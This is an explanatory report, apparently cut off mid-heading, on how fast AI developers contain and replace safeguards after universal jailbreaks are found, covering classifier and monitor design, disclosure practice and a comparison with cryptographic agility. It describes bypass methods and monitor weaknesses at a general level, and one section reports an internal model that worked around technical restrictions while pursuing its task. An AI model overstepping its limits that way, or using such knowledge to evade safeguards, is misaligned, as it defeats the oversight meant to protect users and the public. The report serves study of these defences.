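# How quickly deployed AI safeguards can be replaced after a universal bypass is found

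## Universal bypasses and the safeguards they defeat

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's safeguards against misuse. Many bypasses unlock only one answer or one narrow kind of answer, but a universal bypass is a single reusable technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. When a universal bypass is found, the developer normally responds in two steps. The first, containment, is a fast, often crude measure that stops most use of the bypass. The second, replacement, is a new or retrained safeguard that blocks the bypass durably without refusing too many harmless requests. Safeguard agility is the ability to replace a safeguard quickly without losing protection or service in the meantime. The idea comes from cryptography, where engineers judge a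 system partly by how easily they can replace a broken algorithm.

A developer can quickly replace a bypassed safeguard only if it still hosts the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic host their most capable models and can change the safeguards after release. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developers cannot patch a bypass of such a model because they no longer host the weights. The report covers models released up to October 2025.

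### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user asks a hosted model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Security professionals do this in authorised tests, but criminals do it too, so the wording of the request alone rarely shows whether the model should help. Anthropic's post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 lists four kinds of protection: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes much the same set for the company's flagship model. The details differ between products, but the layers apply to a request in roughly the following order.

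The first safeguards are access controls, which determine which accounts can use which model and under which settings. They are a list of accounts and rules, so staff can change them by editing an entry. An entry can have a very large effect. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under the ordinary settings and 92% with access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved cyber-defenders.

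If the account passes, an input classifier examines the request. A classifier is a separate and usually smaller model that scores text for signs of harm and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Changing the classifier's weights requires training, but staff can change the threshold without it. On Fable 5, the system hands a blocked request to a less capable Claude model, so the conversation can continue.

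The request now reaches the main model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, so the developer cannot replace it separately. To change how the model refuses, the developer has to train it further and then test that its other behaviour has not shifted, which makes this the slowest layer to replace. OpenAI has partly avoided this delay by training a second, more conservative refusal boundary into Astra before release. It can switch this boundary on for accounts it considers risky without retraining the model. Refusal training also does not stop every harmful request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's evaluations with cyber bypasses, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

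An output classifier, also a separate model, then checks what the main model writes. Anthropic at first ran its input and output classifiers independently. Its newer design, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, replaces the pair with one classifier that reads the request and answer together, and puts a probe in front of it. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text. It screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. A false alarm from the probe therefore leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can set the probe to be over-sensitive. Because a probe is so small, retraining it should also take little compute, but it works only with the model it was trained for.

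The last safeguard is the offline monitor, which reviews conversations after they happen and so cannot recall an answer already sent. It identifies accounts to ban, which are added to the access list, and finds examples of new bypasses for the next round of training. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind at Anthropic. After each response, the system adds a short instruction that has Claude assess the safety of the conversation so far. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the comparison is with another classifier, the figures do not account for misuse that both missed. Still, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The instruction is written text, so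 staff can revise it far more easily than model weights.

### Attack success, false positives and the safety margin

Two rates describe how well any of these layers works. The attack success rate is the share of bypass attempts that obtain the harmful output, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers ran 10,000 machine-written bypass prompts against a Claude model with and without classifiers. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic found that the newer design refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of live traffic.

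An attack success rate is an average over the attempts the tester chose to include, and a low average can hide one technique that works nearly every time. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic put a model with these classifiers online for a week and invited the public to break it. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, and one of them found a universal bypass in the last two days.

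Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers choose how wide a safety margin to set, which is the band of probably harmless requests a classifier blocks to be surer of catching the harmful ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model, and at launch the classifier blocked almost all questions about biology. The company spent several weeks rewriting the rules and then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes reduced diversions of biology requests to a weaker model by about 85%.

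### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts bypasses by how far they reach. A minor bypass gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, meaning one that the classifier should have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful bypass obtains only one specific behaviour that the safeguards exist to prevent, while a universal bypass obtains the whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic counts the bypass that preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as minor because, it says, weaker models could find the same software flaws. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the US government had taken the matter seriously enough to impose export controls.

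Testers also define "universal" differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires answers to all eight target questions that are as detailed as those of a model with no defences. Even this test requires judgement. Four participants in the 2025 public trial got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic accepted only one of their techniques as universal. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had to rework it substantially for some of the questions. A developer's promise to contain universal bypasses within some number of days therefore means little unless the developer says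 which test it applies.

Universal bypasses matter most because serious harm usually takes many steps. In its threat model for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI is less worried about a single response that slips past one layer of safeguards, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help across multiple steps. Anthropic likewise says that when harm from a cyberattack depends on completing several steps, a broader bypass is more likely to cover all of them.

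A more reliable bypass gives the developer fewer chances to notice the user. If a task needs ten answers that the safeguards should all block, and each attempt is independent, a user whose technique works three times in four needs about 13 attempts and is blocked about three times. With a technique that works one time in twenty, the user needs about 200 attempts and is blocked about 190 times, and each block is a chance for the developer to notice the account. A narrow bypass that covers only one of the ten steps leaves the user with nine still to solve, but it may be enough if that step was the hard one. For this reason, OpenAI prioritizes broadly reusable techniques but also tracks narrow failures that enable a consequential step.

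### Why repair matters alongside strength

Developers do not expect to reach a point where no bypass exists. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal bypass in every system it had tested. However, the expert time needed to get biological answers rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

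Later results are better for the strongest systems. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques and found no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same combinations yielded hundreds against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the 1,500 were a sample from more than 100 million possible combinations, and the test left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, which the researchers consider particularly effective against well-defended models. The result is therefore good evidence that a universal bypass is hard to find, but weak evidence that none exists.

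The strength of a safeguard and the speed of replacing it also depend on each other. In the 2025 public trial, the classifiers held for five days and failed on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic deliberately left them unchanged all week. In live service, it could have updated them while the attackers were still working. But replacing safeguards quickly helps very little if they are weak. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with its tools could find a universal bypass of Grok 4.5 for about $58 on average. At that price, attackers might find another bypass before the developer had replaced the safeguard that failed.

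### The events on the clock

A bypass has a history with several distinct moments, and claims about speed depend on which two the speaker has in mind.

First use is the first time anyone obtains harmful output with the technique. Developers usually learn this date later, if at all, by searching stored conversations. Publication is the moment the technique becomes available to strangers, which may never happen. The report is the moment the developer learns of the bypass, whether from a researcher, a government or its own monitor.

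Confirmation comes when the developer has reproduced the bypass and accepts that it is one. This can happen long after publication, or not at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said this was not a real bypass. In that dispute, replacement time could be counted from publication but not from confirmation.

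Containment and replacement come next, and outsiders can easily mistake one for the other. Timm and colleagues expected widely circulated prompts to work poorly word for word because developers patch them, but found that the underlying mechanisms often still worked when reworded, so blocking the published wording is containment at best. The last event is a test of the new safeguard by someone independent of the developer, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carried out for Fable 5.

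Response time runs from when the developer first learns of the bypass until either the bypass is contained or the safeguard is replaced, and anyone reporting a figure should say which endpoint they used. The exposure window runs from the bypass's first use or publication until containment. These figures can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows.

| Event | Date | Days from the report |
|---|---|---|
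| First use, by one person in private | 2 March | −9 |
| Publication on a forum | 10 March | −1 |
| Report to the developer | 11 March | 0 |
| Confirmation | 12 March | 1 |
| Containment, by a lower classifier threshold | 13 March | 2 |
| Replacement, by a retrained classifier | 25 March | 14 |
| Independent check | 1 April | 21 |

The developer announces that it fixed the bypass in two days, which is true if counted from report to containment. Counted from confirmation, containment took one day. The exposure window was three days from publication and 11 days from first use, and nobody could have calculated the 11-day figure if the developer had not kept the conversations. Replacement took 14 days, and for 12 of them the lower threshold caused extra refusals for harmless users. Outsiders had no independent reason to believe the repair worked until day 21.

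Another developer might leave a report unread for a week, take three days to confirm it, and contain the bypass two days later. It too could announce a fix in two days, although it contained the bypass 12 days after receiving the report.

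## How long laboratories have taken to respond

Developers rarely publish the date they learned of a bypass or the date they replaced the failed safeguard, and none of the cases below includes both dates for a universal bypass of a model in public use. The case with the most dates is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which concerned a bypass that Anthropic considers minor. Testers working with the developer found most of the universal bypasses, and for those the developer has usually published the outcome but not the repair time.

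### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. A small group of partners also received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. By Friday the US government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, had written code demonstrating how to exploit one. The timeline Anthropic later published omits when the researchers found the bypass and when the company first saw their report, so it is uncertain when the response time began.

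Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that this appeared to be the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

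Anthropic took a few hours to withdraw Fable 5. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, could still use the model through Anthropic's own apps at 9:01pm. He also ran a script that repeatedly sent requests through the company's API, and his access ended at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. This is one customer's log, and others may have lost access earlier or later, but it is the most precise containment time in any of these cases, and someone other than the developer measured it. It shows how quickly a developer can take a hosted model offline, which requires no understanding of the bypass. It does not show how quickly Anthropic could have blocked the technique while keeping the model running.

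#### The dispute over severity

Anthropic complied with the order but argued that the bypass did not justify it. On 12 June, it described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. After two more weeks of testing, it reported that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, bypassing Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic also warned that a general rule of recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have them.

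David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has given a different account, in which the government asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it and the company refused. If he is right, Anthropic knew of the problem before the order arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June, and the response time began earlier. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The two accounts could both be true if officials described the bypass orally and asked for a fix, and Anthropic replied that there was nothing serious to fix.

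Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the outputs in the Amazon report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that finds easy flaws in one program might find harder ones in another. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to the Mythos-class model. On 12 June, the government had no independent way to confirm this, and the industry had no agreed scale for judging the severity of such a technique. Anthropic and several partners therefore began drafting one.

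#### The new classifier and the return

While the model was offline, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train an improved classifier. The company says the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine coding. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report and may not hold for variants, since FAR.AI found that blocked prompts often work again once reworded.

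The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after 19 days. Press accounts differ on the length of the interval. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounded it down to two weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, put it at about three weeks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, counted 19 days to the lifting of the controls, one day too many.

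The 18 or 19 days included more than the replacement of a safeguard, and Anthropic's timeline gives no completion date for the new classifier. In the same period, Anthropic worked with Amazon and the government on the original report, other companies' models were tested, and the government tested the safeguards. Some of the work had little to do with the classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had spent weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to ensure alignment across the government, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also made commitments that a classifier does not need in order to work. According to Stanciuc, it agreed, in exchange for the end of the controls, to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report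 malicious activity to the government.

The government's handling of Mythos 5 also suggests that it was considering more than the repair. On 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Poireault describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so this approval must have depended largely on who would use the model.

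The public dates therefore give only an upper limit on how long the fix took to develop. If Anthropic began work on 12 June, it trained and tested the new classifier in at most 18 days, and the classifier could have been ready much earlier. Unusually, the model was offline, so nobody could exploit the bypass and Anthropic had no safety reason to release an imperfect fix early. A developer repairing a model still in use would have to weigh the benefit of more testing against the risk of leaving the bypass open for longer.

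A routine change to the same model offers a rough comparison. Anthropic announced its revised biology safeguards for Fable 5 on 7 August, 59 days after launch, and the model was suspended for 19 of those days. This was a larger job because the company rewrote the rules on what to block before retraining the classifier. The two cases suggest that changing what a safeguard blocks takes longer than training a classifier to recognise one technique, although two examples from one company are weak evidence.

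#### Why the case was not a universal bypass

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique got past only the safety margin, unblocking the search for software flaws but not more harmful behaviours such as building a chain of exploits. Before launch, the company's own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal bypass by 12 June, and repeated on 30 June that nobody had.

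The best-documented response took 18 days, including both engineering and negotiation, and addressed a narrow bypass. A universal bypass is harder to repair because the developer has to recognise the technique across many kinds of request and check that the new safeguard holds for all of them. That probably takes longer, but no public case shows whether it does.

A second claim from the same week further confuses the record. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* attributes the claim to the hacker Pliny the Liberator and describes the alleged output as harmful cybersecurity and chemistry content. Anthropic disputed the claim and acknowledged no bypass, so there was no repair and there is no response time to measure. 0DIN, which makes tools for testing AI models, nevertheless names Pliny's publication as the immediate cause of the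 government's order, while Anthropic traces the order to the Amazon report. Anthropic's account is more credible because the company reviewed that report with both Amazon and the government, but someone reading the news in June could easily have measured the response time from the wrong bypass.

### Bypasses found by invited testers

Developers learn of many universal bypasses from people they have invited to look for them. Developers know exactly when each of these reports arrived, so they could publish precise response times, but so far they have mostly published summaries.

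Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 produced no response time at all, because the company left its classifiers unchanged throughout.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 came closer to a real response. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal bypass that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks the model carries out itself. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but The Decoder does not report how long they took. The institute could not verify how well the final version held up because the version it had was misconfigured.

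OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that four private testing organisations had access from 3 June 2026 and that OpenAI mitigated all of their findings before launch. The card appeared on 9 July, when the models were already available, so no repair can have taken more than about 36 days. Many were probably much faster, since a bypass found in the final week had to be mitigated within days. OpenAI does not give times for individual bypasses, and "mitigated" could mean anything from adding a rule to a monitor to retraining a classifier.

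OpenAI describes the outcome of the UK institute's tests more cautiously. Between rounds of testing, the institute reported bypasses and OpenAI changed the system. The institute found universal bypasses for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model seemed to lose none of its ability. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific bypasses reported, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

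This is the most informative evidence on response time for universal bypasses, even though it includes no response time. OpenAI could repair individual bypasses between rounds, but the testers still found new ones quickly. If an attacker needs hours and a developer needs days, the developer will be behind most of the time, even if it acts promptly on each report. The test was harder on OpenAI than real life in one respect, because the testers could read the exact wording of its policy and the reasoning of its safety monitor, and could see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers have none of this information and would need longer.

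OpenAI also searched for universal bypasses automatically and used CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, to measure the effect of repairing its safeguards against the best one. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the bypass and 83.6% without it, so the bypass barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the bypass solved 10.0% of the tasks in the first round of testing and none after further changes. This shows that a repair can fully block a known bypass, but the result applies only to that one bypass, and OpenAI gives no dates for the two measurements.

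### OpenAI's pause of an internal model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused access to a model it was testing internally, which could work on a task by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model sometimes worked around technical restrictions while pursuing its task, in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. No user had bypassed a safeguard, but the case is relevant because OpenAI had to build a new safeguard before it could restore access.

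OpenAI's main addition was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions, since each action can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the misses to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

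The length of the pause is unknown. OpenAI wrote on 20 July that access had resumed "several weeks" earlier. The company gives no detection rate for the replayed cases and mentions no outside check of the new monitor. Pausing caused relatively little disruption because only a limited group inside the company used the model. Anthropic, by contrast, described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer can more easily keep a model offline until a proper replacement safeguard is ready when nobody outside the company depends on it.

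Even so, OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the new safeguards conservative, and kept tuning them after the return to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5, whose new classifier blocked more harmless requests at first. In both cases, the date of return is when the safeguard was strict enough to use. The safeguards stopped interfering with legitimate work only later, and neither company has said when.

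### One bypass reported to several developers

Most of what is known about other developers' response times comes from one researcher, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In September 2025 he found a universal bypass that worked on several companies' models. He has not released it, but he tried to inform every affected developer through whatever formal or informal channels he could find.

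The report with the clearest date went to xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that Barton-Cooper sent it to the company's safety address in October 2025. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one of them with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply.

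Its models did become more resistant. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to unblock with the technique in late 2025. When Barton-Cooper ran it again in 2026 on 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, Grok 4 gave a fully harmful answer to 11% of them. Because this was the same model, the company had presumably added safeguards after release. It may have acted on the report without replying, or made a general improvement that happened to cover this technique. Outsiders can't tell whether the response took a few weeks or most of a year, or whether the company ever responded to this bypass in particular.

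The 2026 tests covered 23 models from seven developers, and the technique still worked on many of them. It succeeded on 34% of requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 25% when the model reasoned at length before answering. For the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 16% and 3%. Among models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered nearly every request, as did Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with extended reasoning off. Kimi K2.5's successor, Kimi K3, answered 20% with extended reasoning off and none with it on. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick answered 99%, but its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 gave no clearly harmful answers. Three recent Claude models also gave none, although the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered every request.

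An automated judge scored the answers, so small differences between models may not mean much. It is clearer that in most of these product lines the technique stopped working, or worked less often, when a new model arrived. This makes response times hard to determine, because the developer may simply have trained its next model better. It also leaves people exposed for as long as they use an older model. For models with published weights, such as Kimi K2.5, a later release is the only remedy the developer has.

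Google has said that disclosure programmes are not the right solution for bypasses, because fixing bypasses "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this and point out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of bypasses after seeing only a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports their view to some extent, since Anthropic trained a classifier against a reported technique in 18 days or less. But that technique was narrow, and Google may have meant the deeper work of making a model refuse reliably. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta all exclude bypasses from their programmes for reporting security flaws, which helps explain why so few dated cases involve these companies.

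0DIN has retested a larger set of bypasses, taken from its own catalogue of known techniques, on Anthropic's models. Of these, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it, so 11 is a minimum. The Opus 4.8 result suggests that many bypasses survive from one model to the next. It does not necessarily show that Anthropic failed to respond, because Anthropic had not been told about every technique in the catalogue. 0DIN also sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in results that show a need for it.

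### Security flaws in AI agents

Reports of response times often mix misuse bypasses, in which the user is trying to get harmful help, with security flaws in AI agents (models that can use tools such as a browser or a command line). The most common agent flaw is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file so that the agent acts against its user. A developer can sometimes fix an agent flaw with an ordinary software change, such as removing a permission, without retraining any classifier. Fast repairs of agent flaws are therefore poor evidence that a developer can replace a misuse safeguard quickly.

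Vendors do not always fix flaws in AI agents quickly. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews a series of these flaws that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in 2025. Vendors had fixed some of them, but in what Willison calls "an alarming number of cases" they had not done so within the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger allowed.

These failures are public because Rehberger followed a long-standing custom in computer security. A researcher reports a flaw privately, waits for a fixed period, and then publishes whether or not the vendor has acted. Outsiders can therefore at least learn whether each repair took longer than 90 or 120 days. No such custom exists for misuse bypasses. Publishing a working universal bypass on day 90 could help someone build a weapon, so researchers like Barton-Cooper withhold the details even when a developer never replies.

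### How selective publication distorts the record

Developers decide what most outsiders learn about their response times. Anthropic and OpenAI run reward programmes for bypasses involving biological and chemical weapons, and participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved bypasses without its consent, and OpenAI's cover all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that, as a result, neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly developers respond. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence.

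Developers tend to publish cases that ended well. A system card comes out when a model launches, so it mostly describes bypasses that the developer has already had time to repair. The slowest cases are the most likely to be missing, because a bypass that nobody has repaired has no repair time to report. Suppose a developer learns of ten bypasses, repairs six in five days each, and has still not repaired the other four after 200 days. It can truthfully say that its repairs take five days on average. If the four unrepaired bypasses are included, the average is at least 83 days and rises the longer they stay open.

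Some biases in the public record make responses look slower or less successful than they are. A developer that retrains a classifier every week on what its monitors find has little reason to announce each repair, so its fastest work may never become public. Researchers who were ignored are also more likely to complain in print than those who received a prompt reply, and the one forced withdrawal attracted far more coverage than any routine fix. Overall, the record probably still makes responses to reported bypasses look more successful than they are, but it cannot support a confident estimate of their speed.

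The table lists each dated case of a misuse bypass, as well as OpenAI's internal pause. It includes a response time only where one can be calculated from public dates.

| Case | Dates on the clock | Safeguard changed | Response time | Who says so | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Universal bypass found in the last two days of a seven-day trial | None, by design | None | Anthropic | How fast Anthropic could have updated a live system |
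| Barton-Cooper's universal bypass, xAI | Found September 2025; reported October 2025; much weaker effect on Grok 4 in 2026 | Unconfirmed | None; automated reply only | Barton-Cooper and Gleave on the report and reply | Whether the company acted on the report, and when |
| GPT-5.5, universal cyber bypass | Six hours to develop; no repair dates | Several updates to the safeguards | Not published | The Decoder | Repair time; strength of the final version |
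| GPT-5.6, private testers | Access from 3 June 2026; system card on 9 July | Policies and system-level safeguards | At most about 36 days from report to mitigation | OpenAI | Time for each bypass; whether each fix was containment or replacement |
| GPT-5.6, UK AI Security Institute | Universal bypasses in every round up to launch | Mitigations for the specific bypasses reported | Not published | OpenAI | Dates of each report and repair |
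| Fable 5, Amazon report | Order at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026; one user's access ended at 9:59pm; controls lifted 30 June; access restored from 1 July | Model withdrawn, then a new cyber classifier | Containment: 4 hours 38 minutes from the order. Replacement in service: 19 days from the order | Anthropic; Willison for the end of access | First use; when Anthropic first learned of the bypass; when the classifier was ready |
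| Fable 5, Pliny's claim | Shortly after launch on 9 June 2026 | None announced | None; Anthropic disputes the bypass | VPNCentral | Whether the bypass was real |
| OpenAI's internal model | Paused and restored before 20 July 2026 | New monitor, further training and new tests | Not published | OpenAI | Dates of the pause and return; the monitor's detection rate |

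## What cryptographic agility requires, and how far it applies to AI safeguards

Cryptographers have been replacing weakened algorithms for about fifty years, and the dates of those replacements are much better known than the response times of AI developers. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines crypto agility as what an organisation needs to replace its algorithms "while preserving security and ongoing operations". It is a white paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the federal government. NIST updated the paper on 29 June 2026 without changing the definition.

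A replacement therefore has to meet two conditions: attackers must not be able to exploit the bypass freely during the change, and users must be able to keep working. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 met the first condition within hours but failed the second for 19 days.

### How engineers make algorithms replaceable

Suppose a bank learns that one of its encryption algorithms has a serious weakness. It first has to find every place that uses the algorithm, which may include apps, databases, payment terminals and suppliers' products. Barker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping an inventory of cryptography, using automated tools where possible, and dealing with the most critical data first.

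The bank then has to swap the algorithm, which is much easier if its programmers wrote modular code. In modular code, an application calls a separate library to encrypt data instead of containing the encryption method itself. The library's interface stays the same whichever algorithm it uses, so an administrator can change the algorithm for many applications by editing one policy. The policy can block new encryption with an old algorithm, such as Triple DES, while still letting staff decrypt old files.

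The bank's customers also have to switch algorithms, and they will not all do so on the same day. Many protocols therefore have the two computers negotiate at the start of a connection, comparing the algorithms they support and choosing one that both accept. The bank can add the new algorithm immediately, and each customer starts using it after updating.

Finally, the bank has to retire the old algorithm. Administrators often delay this because they fear cutting off anyone who has not updated. Expiry dates on keys and certificates help because they force a change on a known day.

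Engineers usually cannot alter an algorithm built into a chip, so they have to replace the chip. If old software is too risky to edit, they can put a gateway in front of it to handle the cryptography separately. A classifier in front of a language model similarly adds protection without changing the model's weights.

Agility also makes systems more complicated, because each extra option adds code to test and another setting to get wrong. Barker and colleagues therefore advise designers to remove unused options.

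Organisations can judge their progress using four levels of maturity adapted from NIST's general cybersecurity framework. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for AI safeguards.

| Level | In cryptography | Possible equivalent for AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Partial | Teams choose their own cryptography case by case, with no formal policy | Product teams set up their own classifiers and deal with bypasses as they arrive |
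| 2. Risk-informed | Management has approved a policy, but not every team follows it; inventories are under way | A response plan exists, and staff are listing which safeguards protect which models |
| 3. Repeatable | Roles and procedures are in force, automated tools find and fix weak cryptography, and staff test whether they are ready for a change | All products follow one procedure, and staff rehearse replacing a safeguard |
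| 4. Adaptive | Executives see measurements of agility alongside other business risks, and procedures change in near real time | Executives see response times, and staff revise the procedure after each bypass |

The levels describe how an organisation manages the work and include no time limits. An AI developer could fit the description of level 4 and still take a month to replace a classifier, so a maturity level cannot replace a measured response time. Barker and colleagues separately suggest tracking the time, cost and ease of a migration.

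### Twenty-five years for SHA-1, one day for HAWK

SHA-1 is a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures normally cover the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so someone who can make two files with the same fingerprint may be able to pass one off as the other. Finding such a pair was expected to take about 2⁸⁰ operations, but researchers showed in 2005 that it would take fewer.

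In 2006, NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. Some protocols had to keep accepting them because too many systems depended on SHA-1. Researchers have since demonstrated more powerful and practical attacks, and NIST now recommends completing the move from SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first published weakness.

The slow part of replacing a cryptographic algorithm may be getting organisations to stop using the old one. NIST standardised AES, the successor to Triple DES, in 2001, but organisations went on using Triple DES, and NIST did not disallow it until 2024. Certificates make replacement particularly difficult. An authority that vouches for websites may have a certificate that lasts for decades, and software that drops the certificate's signature algorithm can no longer accept anything the authority has signed.

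HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was one of nine candidates in the third round of a NIST selection process. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours of work with one researcher. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for standardisation, the attack reduced the estimated number of operations needed to break the scheme from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is still far too many to carry out, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, one day after the attack became public.

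HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the scheme's parameters. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), co-designer Léo Ducas explains that a secure version is possible but would be too inefficient to compete. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off when it widens a classifier's safety margin. HAWK's designers could avoid the trade-off by withdrawing the scheme, which interrupted no one's work because nobody had deployed it.

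The one-day figure also depends on when the count starts, as does any response time for a bypass. Anthropic had shared the attack with the designers in June, so the designers had known about it for four to eight weeks.

### Where AI developers have the easier task

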